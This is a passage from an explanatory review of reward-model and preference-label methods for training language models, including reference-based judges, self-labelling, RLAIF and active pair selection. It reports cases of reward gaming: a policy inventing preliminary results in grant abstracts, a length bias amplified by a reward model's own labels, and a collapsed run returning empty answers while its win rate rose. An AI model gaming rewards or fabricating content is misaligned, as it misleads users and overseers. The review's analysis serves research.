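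The account depends on the judge being able to find the deeper differences, which may be why larger judges helped RAL. In GAD, however, pairing a 3-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge instead of an equal-sized one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8. GAD has no gate, so the larger judge may have become too strong, but RAL and GAD were also tested on very different tasks.

### Matching the references is not the same as being preferred to them

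Even a perfect judge that used no shortcuts would reward similarity to the references. This is the same as rewarding correctness when a question has one right answer and every reference gives it, but when there are many acceptable answers of varying quality, a better answer can score lower because it is less similar to the references.

Suppose 30% of the reference answers about sleep recommend seeing a doctor if the problem lasts, and people prefer those answers. A policy that always gives this advice should please people more than the references do. But a perfect judge would score its answers at 0.3/(0.3 + 1), or 0.23, and would score an answer without the advice close to 1. Training would push the policy to leave the advice out 70% of the time.

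Imitation also limits how good a policy can get, because one that matched the references perfectly would win only half of its comparisons with them. OpenAI's summarisation policy already won more than half against the Reddit posters' own summaries, so learning to imitate the posters perfectly would have made it worse.

The story experiment allows a direct comparison between the two goals. Its "verifier" was really a preference judgement, since a language model compared each generated story with a human one and rewarded the better of the two. According to a different and stronger model, GPT-5.5, the results were as follows:

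- With only the judge's reward, the stories stayed close to the human ones in features such as genre, tone and pacing, but they won only slightly more often than before.
- With only the preference reward, the policy won most often, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.
- With both, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, nearly as high as with preferences alone, and the stories stayed varied.

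A policy that matched the human stories would have won 50% of the time, so the judge-only policy must have matched the features that Damani and colleagues measured but not whatever makes a story good. The preference reward supplied most of the improvement in quality, and the judge kept the policy from over-optimizing that reward. This is a good reason to combine the two signals, although no people rated the stories.

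The grant abstracts show a different problem with imitation. Real applicants describe their preliminary results, so an abstract without any would be easy to spot. The policy was given only a title and learned to make results up. In one abstract, it wrote that the applicants' treatment for kidney injury had already outperformed a leading drug candidate in mice. Invented results help an abstract pass as real, but making them up would be a serious fault in an assistant. As a next step, Bou and colleagues propose giving real results to both the policy and the judge.

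Reference answers also contain little information about which of two flawed answers is worse. If the references include nothing like either answer, a perfect judge scores both zero. A human comparison provides this information because the labeller has to choose even when both answers are bad.

Real judges are imperfect and do score flawed answers differently. In RAL's arithmetic tasks, wrong answers numerically closer to the right one tended to score higher, especially with larger judges. That helped the policy improve and did no harm because the right answer still scored highest. With advice, the more convincing of two flawed answers could be the more dangerous one. A fluent sleep plan with an invented supplement dose resembles a good reference answer more than a vague suggestion to relax does, so the judge may well prefer it, though most people who knew the dose was invented would choose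 the vague suggestion.

### How far the results apply to helpfulness and harmlessness

RAL has not been tested on either quality. Its best results come from tasks with short, checkable answers, which leave little room for style and so remove the easiest shortcut.

GAD provides the closest evidence on helpfulness, because it trained on 200,000 real chat prompts. Human evaluators compared three of its policies with the original models and with fine-tuned versions. In almost all of these comparisons, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time. A judge trained without preference labels therefore seems able to make a chat model more helpful, at least when a much stronger model supplies the references.

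The claim that GAD's largest policy equalled GPT-5-Chat is weaker. GPT-4o gave the scores and was told to consider the level of detail. The policy's answers averaged 439 tokens, a third more than GPT-5-Chat's 329, so length may explain some of its score. A policy that had learned to match its references would not have exceeded their length by so much.

The method is cheap, at about $800 in total. The 200,000 references would cost about $200 at the $0.001 per machine-generated example used earlier. Training the largest policy took about 30 hours on 16 GPUs, or roughly $600 at $1.25 per GPU-hour. The same $800 would buy between 800 and 1,600 human comparisons at the generic price.

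RARO's results on poetry are less encouraging for open-ended writing. With GPT-5 as the judge, its 7-billion-parameter policy won 25% of comparisons with published poems. That is much better than the 5.9% for fine-tuning, but still well short of matching the published poems. The rewards also swung up and down during training.

None of the five methods' experiments measured harmlessness, which is probably harder to learn from reference answers. Good answers to harmful requests are often refusals, which tend to share a few stock phrases, so a judge could learn to recognise the phrases instead of the harm. A policy could then open with a standard apology and still give the dangerous instructions. References also don't show how severe a failure is, which matters a great deal for harmlessness. An unnecessary refusal and a working recipe for a poison are both unlike a good reference, but the recipe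 is much worse.

Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons contain this kind of information, and a developer who already has such labels gains nothing by leaving them out. GAD could still update its judge frequently while adding APO's loss on the old human pairs, and R-AIRL could include purpose-written harmful answers among its corrupted references. None of the five teams tried combining a continually updated judge with human preference pairs.

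## Letting models produce the new labels

A reward model has to rank the policy's own answers, and reference answers don't help much with that. A language model can compare two of these answers for a fraction of a cent. Several methods therefore use pseudo-labels in place of new human labels. These may come from the order in which training produced the answers, the reward model's scores, a policy that extends a small set of existing labels, or a separate model.

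### How a reward model can confirm its own mistakes

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. It scores a sensible sleep plan with eight tips at 1.0, and a plan with twenty tips and an invented supplement dose at 1.5. These scores predict that 62% of people would choose the longer plan, but 70% would actually choose the shorter one. If the reward model labels this pair, it will mark the longer plan as preferred, and training on that label will make the mistake worse.

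Let $d$ be the longer plan's score minus the shorter plan's, and $p$ the share of labels that favour the longer plan. The slope of the average Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d} = \sigma(d) - p.$$

Training lowers the gap $d$ when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. With human labels, $p$ is 0.30 and the slope is 0.32, so the gap shrinks and eventually reverses. With the reward model's own label, $p$ is 1 and the slope is −0.38, so the gap widens. If the developer records the reward model's estimate of 62% instead of a clear win, the slope is zero and the reward model learns nothing from the pair.

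Self-labelling can still help if the mistakes are random. A model trained on thousands of such labels can learn the pattern behind the correct ones and become more accurate than the labels. But if the labels consistently favour longer responses, the model learns that bias too, and more labels reinforce it. Correcting the bias requires information that the reward model doesn't have. Discarding doubtful labels won't help if the same reward model is used to identify them.

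### Labels from the order of training

If a round of training improves the policy, its new answers should usually be better than its old ones. Shi, Huang and colleagues turn this assumption into labels in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025). Their method alternates between two steps:

1. The policy gives several answers to each prompt, and the current reward model scores them. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the shortest of the above-average answers to the lowest-scoring one.
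2. The old and new policies both answer a separate set of prompts. The reward model trains on these pairs, with the new policy's answer always labelled as better. It also trains on some pairs that the original reward model labelled.

A filter removes a pair if the current reward model scores the new answer below the old one by at least one standard deviation of the old answers' scores. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the filter keeps a pair whose new answer scores 0.3 lower, with the new answer still labelled as better, but removes a pair whose new answer scores 1.0 lower.

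Only the pairs with small disagreements can correct the reward model. The policy has learned from thousands of scores, so its overall direction may be more reliable than any single score. But the loop uses no outside judgement. If the reward model has pushed the policy towards long plans with invented doses, Mutual-Taught labels those plans as improvements, and the filter keeps them because they score highly. The paper's convergence proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the pseudo-labels are unbiased.

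The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and a reward model of the same size. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's own. The comparison method, iterative DPO, labels each round's new answers with a fixed reward model.

| Policy | Length-adjusted win rate | Unadjusted win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
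| Before training | 23.1% | 23.1% | 1,899 |
| Iterative DPO, round one | 33.6% | 33.8% | 1,989 |
| Iterative DPO, round two | 43.4% | 42.3% | 1,961 |
| Iterative DPO, round three | 47.2% | 48.7% | 1,930 |
| Mutual-Taught, round one | 38.4% | 37.3% | 1,943 |
| Mutual-Taught, round two | 54.1% | 55.9% | 2,177 |

After two policy rounds, Mutual-Taught was 6.9 points ahead of iterative DPO, which had three. Its answers were 13% longer, even though the first step favours short ones. The win rate in the first column adjusts for length, so length alone probably doesn't explain the lead.

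Mutual-Taught was already 4.8 points ahead of iterative DPO after round one, before its reward model had changed, so part of its lead doesn't come from the new labels. One likely reason for the early lead is that it keeps the best of several saved versions of the policy. In round two, with the updated reward model, Mutual-Taught gained 15.7 points, while iterative DPO gained 9.8.

Another test supports using training order. When Shi and colleagues trained the reward model only on pairs that the original reward model had labelled, the policy scored 6.3 points lower on AlpacaEval 2, which would leave it roughly level with iterative DPO.

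They also tested the reward model on the trained policy's answers, which the APO team did not do. Each version of the reward model chose among the policy's answers to 2,000 prompts, and GPT-4, rather than people, compared the choices. The updated versions did progressively better against the original. GPT-4 had labelled none of the loop's pairs, so this is good evidence that the reward model adapted, at least to GPT-4's preferences. On RewardBench, the average score rose from 84.7 to 87.0, and all of the gain came from the reasoning questions.

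The reward model also decides when training should stop. In each round, Mutual-Taught keeps the saved policy whose answers most often score above the previous policy's, and it ends training if that share is below 60%. Shi and colleagues tried this over four shorter rounds:

| Round | New answer scored higher by the reward model | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
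| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The rule correctly rejected the fourth round, but the reward model still favoured the new policy even though GPT-4 rated it clearly worse. A threshold of 55% would have accepted the worse policy, and a developer without an outside test could not know which threshold to choose.

### Labels from the reward model's own scores

Reward Learning on Policy, which OCRM outperformed, labels new pairs using agreement among the policy's answers as well as the reward model's scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024), Lang, Huang and Li have the policy answer each prompt ten times and group the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the answers, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred answer, and a random answer from outside the group becomes the rejected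 one. The reward model trains on these pairs and the original preference pairs, and the policy then trains again, starting from the supervised model.

The extra signal is how much the policy's own answers to a prompt agree. It works best when a prompt has one right answer, because correct answers tend to agree with each other more than wrong ones do. It is little use for open-ended requests. The method accepted a prompt asking for synonyms of "tenacious" but rejected one about what fruit to add to a fruit salad. It would probably reject the sleep question too, since ten plans with different tips rarely mean the same thing. If most of the plans include the same made-up supplement dose, the signal favours plans with that error.

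Lang and colleagues compared several ways of making the labels, using a simulated annotator to measure the labels' accuracy and the final policy's win rate.

| Source of the label | Label accuracy | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy compares two of its answers | 52% | 46.0% |
| The reward model ranks two answers | 56% | 48.9% |
| Largest group, whatever its size | 55% | 48.7% |
| Largest group, if it holds at least half the answers | 59% | 50.2% |

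Ordinary PPO reached 46.8%, so the best labels added 3.4 points even though 41% of them were wrong. Human evaluators also gave the new policy a higher win rate, 57.4% against 55.1% for PPO, but with 805 prompts a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Some of the gain may come from changing the reward model and restarting the policy, as with OCRM. That would explain why the reward model's own rankings seemed to help despite adding no new information.

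The preferred answers averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. Lang and colleagues regard the longer answers as more comprehensive. That may be true, but a reward model that gave too much weight to length would produce the same difference.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that feeds the policy's hidden states into the reward model. Hidden states are the vectors the policy computes internally as it processes an answer. These vectors change as the policy trains, so the reward model receives information about the current policy as well as the text. In tests, answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels.

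After every policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group and trains the reward model to keep them in that order. A second loss term spreads the group's scores further apart. This training changes only the scoring layer and the small module that reads the hidden states, so updating at every step adds little computing time.

The table shows results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the others in its group.

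| Method | Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Reddit summaries, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Extra reward model training on labelled pairs beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on the reward model's own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |
| R2M without the Bradley–Terry loss | 31.5% | – |
| R2M without the spreading term | 32.3% | – |
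| R2M with random noise instead of hidden states | 25.4% | – |
| R2M without updating the reward model | 24.4% | 50.6% |

The noise test shows that the hidden states matter. R2M kept about half of its gain on AlpacaEval 2 without the Bradley–Terry loss, which uses the pseudo-labels, so the pseudo-labels matter less than one might expect. Self-labelling without hidden states did worse than R2M on both tasks and reduced the win rate on summaries by more than eight points. Huang and colleagues attribute these weaker results to labels based on the reward model's own scores. They may be right, but extra training on existing labels reduced the win rate on summaries just as much.

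With R2M, the Llama policy's answers averaged 2,011 characters, compared with 2,186 for plain RLOO, so self-labelling does not always amplify a preference for length. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6% without any new labels. This gain is surprisingly large, but it was measured on a fixed dataset, not on the trained policy's answers.

Huang and colleagues argue that the spreading term won't create false differences, because random errors in the scores cancel out over many groups. But if longer answers consistently score a little higher, that bias remains, and the spreading term raises their scores further. Hidden states don't remove this risk, since they contain no information about what people would have chosen.

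### Extending a small set of labels

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* introduces Stackelberg Self-Annotated Preference Optimization (SSAPO), which first trains a policy with DPO on only 2,000 externally labelled preference pairs, about 3% of UltraFeedback. Chu and colleagues describe these pairs as human-labelled, but UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. Buying 2,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000 at the generic price of $0.50 to $1 each. Over three rounds, the policy then ranks its own answers to 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts and trains on those rankings.

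To limit the damage from bad self-labels, SSAPO imagines an adversary that can alter the data slightly, and trains the policy for the worst case. Let $\xi$ be the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' DPO scores, and $\hat\alpha_\pi$ the distribution of those gaps in the data under policy $\pi$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\alpha:\;W_1(\alpha,\hat\alpha_\pi)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}[\log\sigma(\xi)],$$

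where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance and $\epsilon$ limits how far the adversary can move the gaps on average. Chu and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has a regret of at most $2\epsilon$. In other words, for any distribution the adversary could choose, its expected log-likelihood is within $2\epsilon$ of the best any policy could achieve.

This guarantee covers only small errors. If every gap is 0.5, reversing a label changes its gap by 1.0, from 0.5 to −0.5, so the recommended $\epsilon$ of 0.01 allows for reversing about 1% of the labels. Lang and colleagues' best pseudo-labels were wrong 41% of the time. The guarantee also starts from the policy's own labels, so if most of those labels favour longer responses, SSAPO's worst case is still close to a biased dataset.

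The paper's mathematics raises another doubt. If the gaps can take any value, the worst case equals the ordinary DPO objective minus $\epsilon$. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the robust policy would be the same as DPO's. SSAPO differs because it restricts the range of the gaps and approximates the loss with straight lines. If the worst-case objective is what matters, a closer approximation should help, but going from six lines to seven lowered the length-adjusted win rate from 23.2% to 19.1%. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop to an unstable solver.

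Even so, the results are strong for such a small seed. On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral 7B policy scored 9.0% with DPO on the seed alone and 24.4% with SSAPO. A Llama-3-8B policy rose from 20.6% to 33.3%. Setting $\epsilon$ to zero removes the adversary, and the Mistral policy still reached 19.8%, so about 70% of its gain came from ordinary self-labelling.

Some of the improvement seems to come from longer responses. The Mistral policy's win rate was 35.8% without the adjustment for length, 11 points higher than with it. When the policy had been trained on the seed alone, its unadjusted rate was slightly lower than its adjusted one. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, fell from 6.81 to 6.68.

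To test the effect of noise, Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the seed labels and trained again. The Mistral policy's length-adjusted win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, but the Llama policy's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%, the best result in the paper. That rise is hard to explain if the seed labels are supposed to supply the outside information. Chu and colleagues suggest that the noise prevented overfitting. Results may also vary a lot between runs, or the Llama policy's score may depend little on whether the seed labels are correct.

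### Using a separate language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) brings in much more outside information. The developer gives a capable language model two answers and written criteria, and asks which answer is better. Unlike the judges in the previous section, this model doesn't learn to recognise reference answers. It may be able to detect that a supplement dose has no basis, which the reward model could not have learned from labels on one-sentence answers. Anthropic introduced the term RLAIF with Constitutional AI, a method in which written principles guide the feedback.

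Machine labels have become even cheaper relative to human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated $0.06 per machine label and $0.67 per human label. Lambert's 2026 figures are less than $0.01 for a label from a leading model and $1 or more for a human label, sometimes over $10. At those prices, a round of 20,000 comparisons costs less than $200 with a model and at least $20,000 with people.

The usefulness of machine labels therefore depends on how well they match people's. Liu and colleagues also ask how any bias in the machine labels affects the trained policy. Lambert describes human data as noisy but with little bias. Machine labels tend to be less noisy but more biased, and collecting more of them reduces the noise without removing the bias.

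Recent measurements of agreement vary widely with the task:

- *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a response broke a specific written rule. The model agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.
- *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested judgements about privacy, where leading models disagreed substantially with each other. Agreement with the researchers' own labels on information leaks, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.45. It rose to 0.59 when the models also received human annotations for the same prompt.
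- *AltRA-Test* (2026) checked whether a model could replace one human annotator without an unacceptable loss of agreement in the group. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Where people hardly agree with each other, even a pass means little.

The rule-checking result suggests that narrow questions are safer. A model can judge "Does this plan recommend a dose without giving a source?" more consistently than "Which plan is better?" But consistent labels are not necessarily accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. It also cites evidence that models favour their own answers, possibly because the text is familiar to them. A panel of small models from different families can match human ratings better than one large model,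 so using a panel is a sensible precaution if the policy and the labeller are related.

Human labellers have a length bias too. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, adjusting for length reduced the win rate over the supervised model from 67% to 63% for one policy trained on AI feedback, and from 74% to 67% for the policy trained on human labels.

### When the policy rewards itself

Self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the separate model for judging answers. The policy writes several answers, scores them itself, trains on its own rankings and repeats the process. Unless the developer adds other information, the process draws only on what the policy had learned before it began.

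Shi and colleagues tested a later version, Meta-Rewarding. They first fine-tuned the policy on GPT-4o's judgements to make it better at scoring, so the training did use outside information at the start. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 34.2% in the first round, then to 36.4% and 37.5% in the next two. A single round of DPO with a separate reward model, using the same prompts, reached 44.3%.

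Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. But their result uses a simplified reward, the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives an answer. Training on this reward makes likely answers more likely. At one setting of the KL penalty, the exact update squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to one. If a policy has two possible answers to a prompt and gives the worse one 60% of the time, three rounds of this update raise that figure to 69%, 84% and then 96%.

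By the theorem's standard, this is a success, because a policy fails only if it gives its most likely answer no more than half the time. Fu and colleagues therefore explain how self-rewarding can make a policy more consistent, but not why people would like its answers more. Consistency may still help in mathematics, where a model's most common answer is often correct.

### Is comparing easier than generating?

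Defenders of these methods can reply that comparing answers may be easier than writing them. RLHF already relies on this for people. A policy might include an invented dose in one plan out of ten but detect the error when comparing that plan with another. The comparison would then contain information the policy didn't use when writing the plan, and training on it could improve the policy without outside help.

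The reply is plausible for capable models but has little support for weaker ones. Lang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy was right only 52% of the time when it compared its own answers. Current models are far stronger, and *EUDAIMONIA* suggests they can apply a clear rule almost as consistently as people.

The reply also applies better to some methods than to others. A language model that compares two answers using written criteria is doing a different task from writing them. In the theorem, the reward is the policy's own probability, so there is no separate comparison. A reward model that trains on its own rankings has already compared the answers, and repeating the comparison adds nothing unless something else changes, such as the hidden states in R2M.

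A model that compares answers well can still share the errors of the model that wrote them. If the policy has learned that an invented dose is standard advice, it will probably both recommend that dose and prefer answers that contain it. A developer can look for such shared errors by having people label 400 of the same pairs and checking where their labels differ from the model's. If people choose the longer answer 55% of the time and the model chooses it 70% of the time, the model has a length bias that filtering by its own confidence will not reveal.

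## Buying fewer fresh labels and choosing them well

It takes human judgement to reveal such shared errors, so the main alternative to label-free adaptation is to keep asking people to compare the policy's latest answers, but on far fewer pairs. In the most striking result of this kind, Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional training on 200,000. At the generic price, that would cut a labelling bill of $100,000 to $200,000 by about 90%. But the labels came from a simulated annotator, so the saving with real people is unknown.

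### Four ways to spend the same labels

The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The simulated annotator was a much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers in a pair, turned the scores into a Bradley–Terry probability and sampled a choice from it, so its labels were noisy, as people's are. The team had 200,000 training prompts and asked for one comparison for each.

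They compared four training schemes.

| Scheme | Source of the answers | When the models change | Pair sent for labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Supervised model | Once, after all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retraining both models from their starting points on all labels so far | Random |
| Online | Current policy | A small update after every 64 labels | Random two of 16 answers |
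| Information-directed | Current policy | A small update after every 64 labels | The two of 16 answers whose comparison should be most informative |

In earlier versions of online training, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could return to a copy saved before the collapse or lower the learning rate, but both remedies led to a lower win rate. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the training signal.

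For an answer $y$ compared with another answer $y'$, the signal is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $P$ is the reward model's predicted probability and $\epsilon$ is the nudge. Training raises the probability of $y$ when the signal is positive and lowers it when the signal is negative. Each pair enters training in both orders. If the reward model gives the better answer a 70% chance of winning, the two signals without the nudge are +0.20 and −0.20. With an invented $\epsilon$ of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15, so training rewards the better answer more than it punishes the worse one.

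Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering an answer's probability raises the probability of something else, which may be worse. Raising the probability of an answer the policy has just given is safer.

The KL penalty is also unusual because it keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of the supervised model. Ackermann and colleagues used a similar moving reference, which accounted for most of their gain.

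### Finding an informative pair

The information-directed scheme chooses pairs using an estimate of where the reward model might be wrong. A reward model usually has one "head", the final layers that turn the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. Asghari and colleagues added 100 more heads, which increased the model's size by less than 5%. Each contains a small network with fixed random weights and another that trains on the labels. The random weights make the heads' predictions differ at the start. Training brings the predictions together on the kinds of answer that the labels cover, so any remaining differences indicate a gap in the labels.

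For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which form 120 possible pairs. Every head predicts the annotator's choice for every pair, and the annotator labels the pair whose predictions vary most across heads, as measured by variance.

Three invented pairs of answers to the sleep question show what this rule selects. Suppose the heads fall into two equal groups.

| Pair | Prediction of half the heads | Prediction of the other half | Variance | Expected information |
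|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific sentence against vague sentence | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Two equally good plans in different words | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Eight-tip plan against 20-tip plan | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |

The last column measures how much the label should reveal about which heads are right. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. For the two long plans, this is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If the labeller prefers the shorter plan, the odds that the heads predicting 90% are right rise from even to 9:1. A label on either of the other pairs can't help identify which heads are right.

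A simpler rule would choose pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. It would rank the pair of equally good plans as highly as the pair of long ones, even though the label on the equally good plans is random and provides no useful information.

The pairs that Asghari and colleagues' model selected follow the same logic. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

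The method can miss an error that all the heads share. They use the same underlying network and train on the same labels, so all 100 might overrate plans with an invented supplement dose. The variance would then be low, and the pairs that most need a human label would seem not to need one. The random networks make this less likely but can't rule it out.

### What produced the tenfold gain

The tenfold figure combines two changes. With the move from offline to online training, the annotator labels the current policy's answers, and the labels take effect immediately. Information-directed training then changes which pairs the annotator sees. It also replaces a simple head with a more complex one, but that change alone did not help the other schemes. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and pair selection each bring large gains, but they quantify only the combined gain.

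The saving also depends on the baseline. Offline training uses no labels on a trained policy's answers, whereas Anthropic and Meta were already collecting fresh labels every week or so several years ago. A developer who already collects labels in rounds has some of the benefit and should expect to save less than 90%.

The simulated annotator also scored the final policies, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have scored higher. Unlike a group of human labellers, it applies one consistent set of preferences and never gets tired. The researchers developed all four schemes by trial and error and deliberately left out some of the details needed to reproduce them, which makes the result hard to check.

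The most striking claim is that the gain will reach 1,000-fold, with a million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. The team fitted each scheme's win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for each scheme. Under this formula, a gain that grows from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million requires $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed scheme as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230. A billion labels is also 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 available for offline training, so the experiment says little about what offline training would do at that scale.

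### When random pairs do as well

Other studies disagree about whether choosing pairs is worth the effort. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing them. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote answers, a reward model with several heads estimated their quality, and a selection rule picked two. An LLM then judged which was better. The team used the resulting data to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a separate reward model.

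| How the pair was chosen | Average gain on four benchmarks after DPO | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 points | 27.8 points |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted quality gap (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Large predicted quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large Qwen model's answer against a small one's, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

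For DPO, choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random. It was no better for the reward model, where the difference was under two points on RewardBench 2, which the team treats as noise. Choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality worked much better. DPO produced a better policy with 5,000 to 10,000 of those pairs than with 60,000 random ones, hence the claim that one-sixth of the data is enough. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset, a much smaller reduction.

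The method in the last row gave the best DPO result without using any judgements. It treats the larger model's answer as the better one. For DPO, a clear difference between the answers evidently mattered more than a carefully chosen question. But the method worked poorly for training a reward model and was much weaker with two alternatives to DPO.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Asghari and colleagues. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, so the pair has to be a good training example for the policy as well as informative to label. In the DeepMind scheme, the label mainly improves the reward model, and the policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 answers. A subtle comparison can therefore improve the reward model even if it isn't a good example for the policy.

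*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) reports the strongest evidence against active selection. The experiments used online DPO on models with up to 7 billion parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as labellers. The selection rule picked prompts on which the policy spread its probability widely, then pairs with the largest gap between the two answers' DPO scores. It did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs and was sometimes much worse. With GPT-5-mini as the labeller for harmlessness, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy won 85% of comparisons with its starting model after training on random pairs, but 66% after training on selected ones.

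Selection did seem to protect one fragile model. With random pairs, Gemma-2B lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks under two of the labelling models, because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, it lost almost nothing. In one collapsed run, the policy ended up returning empty answers while its win rate rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues tested only this rule, which favours pairs where the policy already has a strong preference. That is nearly the opposite of looking for disagreement between heads, so the study is evidence against using active selection by default, but not against the DeepMind method in particular.

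They also object that selection made each training cycle 20 times as long, taking 181 seconds instead of nine. That is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels. When people supply them, the extra 172 seconds cost about six cents at the GPU price of $1.25 an hour used earlier, far less than a single human label.

Evidence from real labellers is also discouraging, although it comes from simulated control tasks, such as handling a pen, rather than language. When *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowdsourced labels, none of the methods it tested did better with selected comparisons than with random ones, although its own method had often done well with labels from a single simulated annotator. Disagreement among the crowdworkers may explain the difference, since a method that assumes one set of preferences can treat disagreement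 as uncertainty that more labels would resolve.

### Designing the questions in advance

Statisticians have long studied how to get the most information from a limited number of measurements, a field called optimal experimental design. Several teams have recently applied it to preference labels, but they disagree about what information the labels should provide.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a developer needs to know only which answer is better. Suppose the reward model estimates that one answer scores 2.5 points above another, give or take 2.0. The range from 0.5 to 4.5 is wide, but the winner isn't in doubt. For another pair, the estimate is 0.1, give or take 0.5. That range is much narrower, but it includes zero, so either answer could be better. Their method chooses the pair with the largest value of

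$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|.$$

The two pairs score −0.5 and 0.4, so the labeller sees the pair with the narrower range. Many earlier methods would have picked the other.

The saving can be large when only a few comparisons are close. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with $d$ independent kinds of comparison, where the true difference is a small $\epsilon$ for one kind and 1 for the rest. A method that uses only the width of the range needs a number of labels roughly proportional to $d/\epsilon^2$, while theirs needs a number roughly proportional to $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, those expressions come to 10,000 and 200.

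The main test used existing human labels from Anthropic's dataset, revealed in batches of 50, to train only a simple head on top of a frozen model. The head predicted held-out choices more accurately when the rule picked the pairs to label than when random selection or any of four other rules did. The rule's goal suits best-of-n selection better than PPO, for which a developer may also want labels on some pairs whose winner is already clear.

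Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, aim directly at the final policy. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall of a DPO policy trained on $n$ comparisons is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $I$ measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's answers, and $\Sigma_D$ measures how much the chosen comparisons reveal about each parameter. The dagger marks a generalised inverse, and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of the product.

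If each comparison informs only one parameter, the trace is the sum of each parameter's importance divided by its share of the labels. Suppose one parameter is four times as important as another. Splitting the labels evenly gives $4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10$. If the more important parameter gets two-thirds of the labels, the trace falls to its minimum, $4/0.667 + 1/0.333 = 9$. This split needs 10% fewer labels than the even one for the same result.

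This method has the practical advantage of choosing every pair before labelling begins. The developer generates many answers per prompt, computes the design from the starting policy and sends the labellers a single batch. The guarantee requires the best policy to be fairly close to the starting one, so the method suits a first round better than a long series of rounds.

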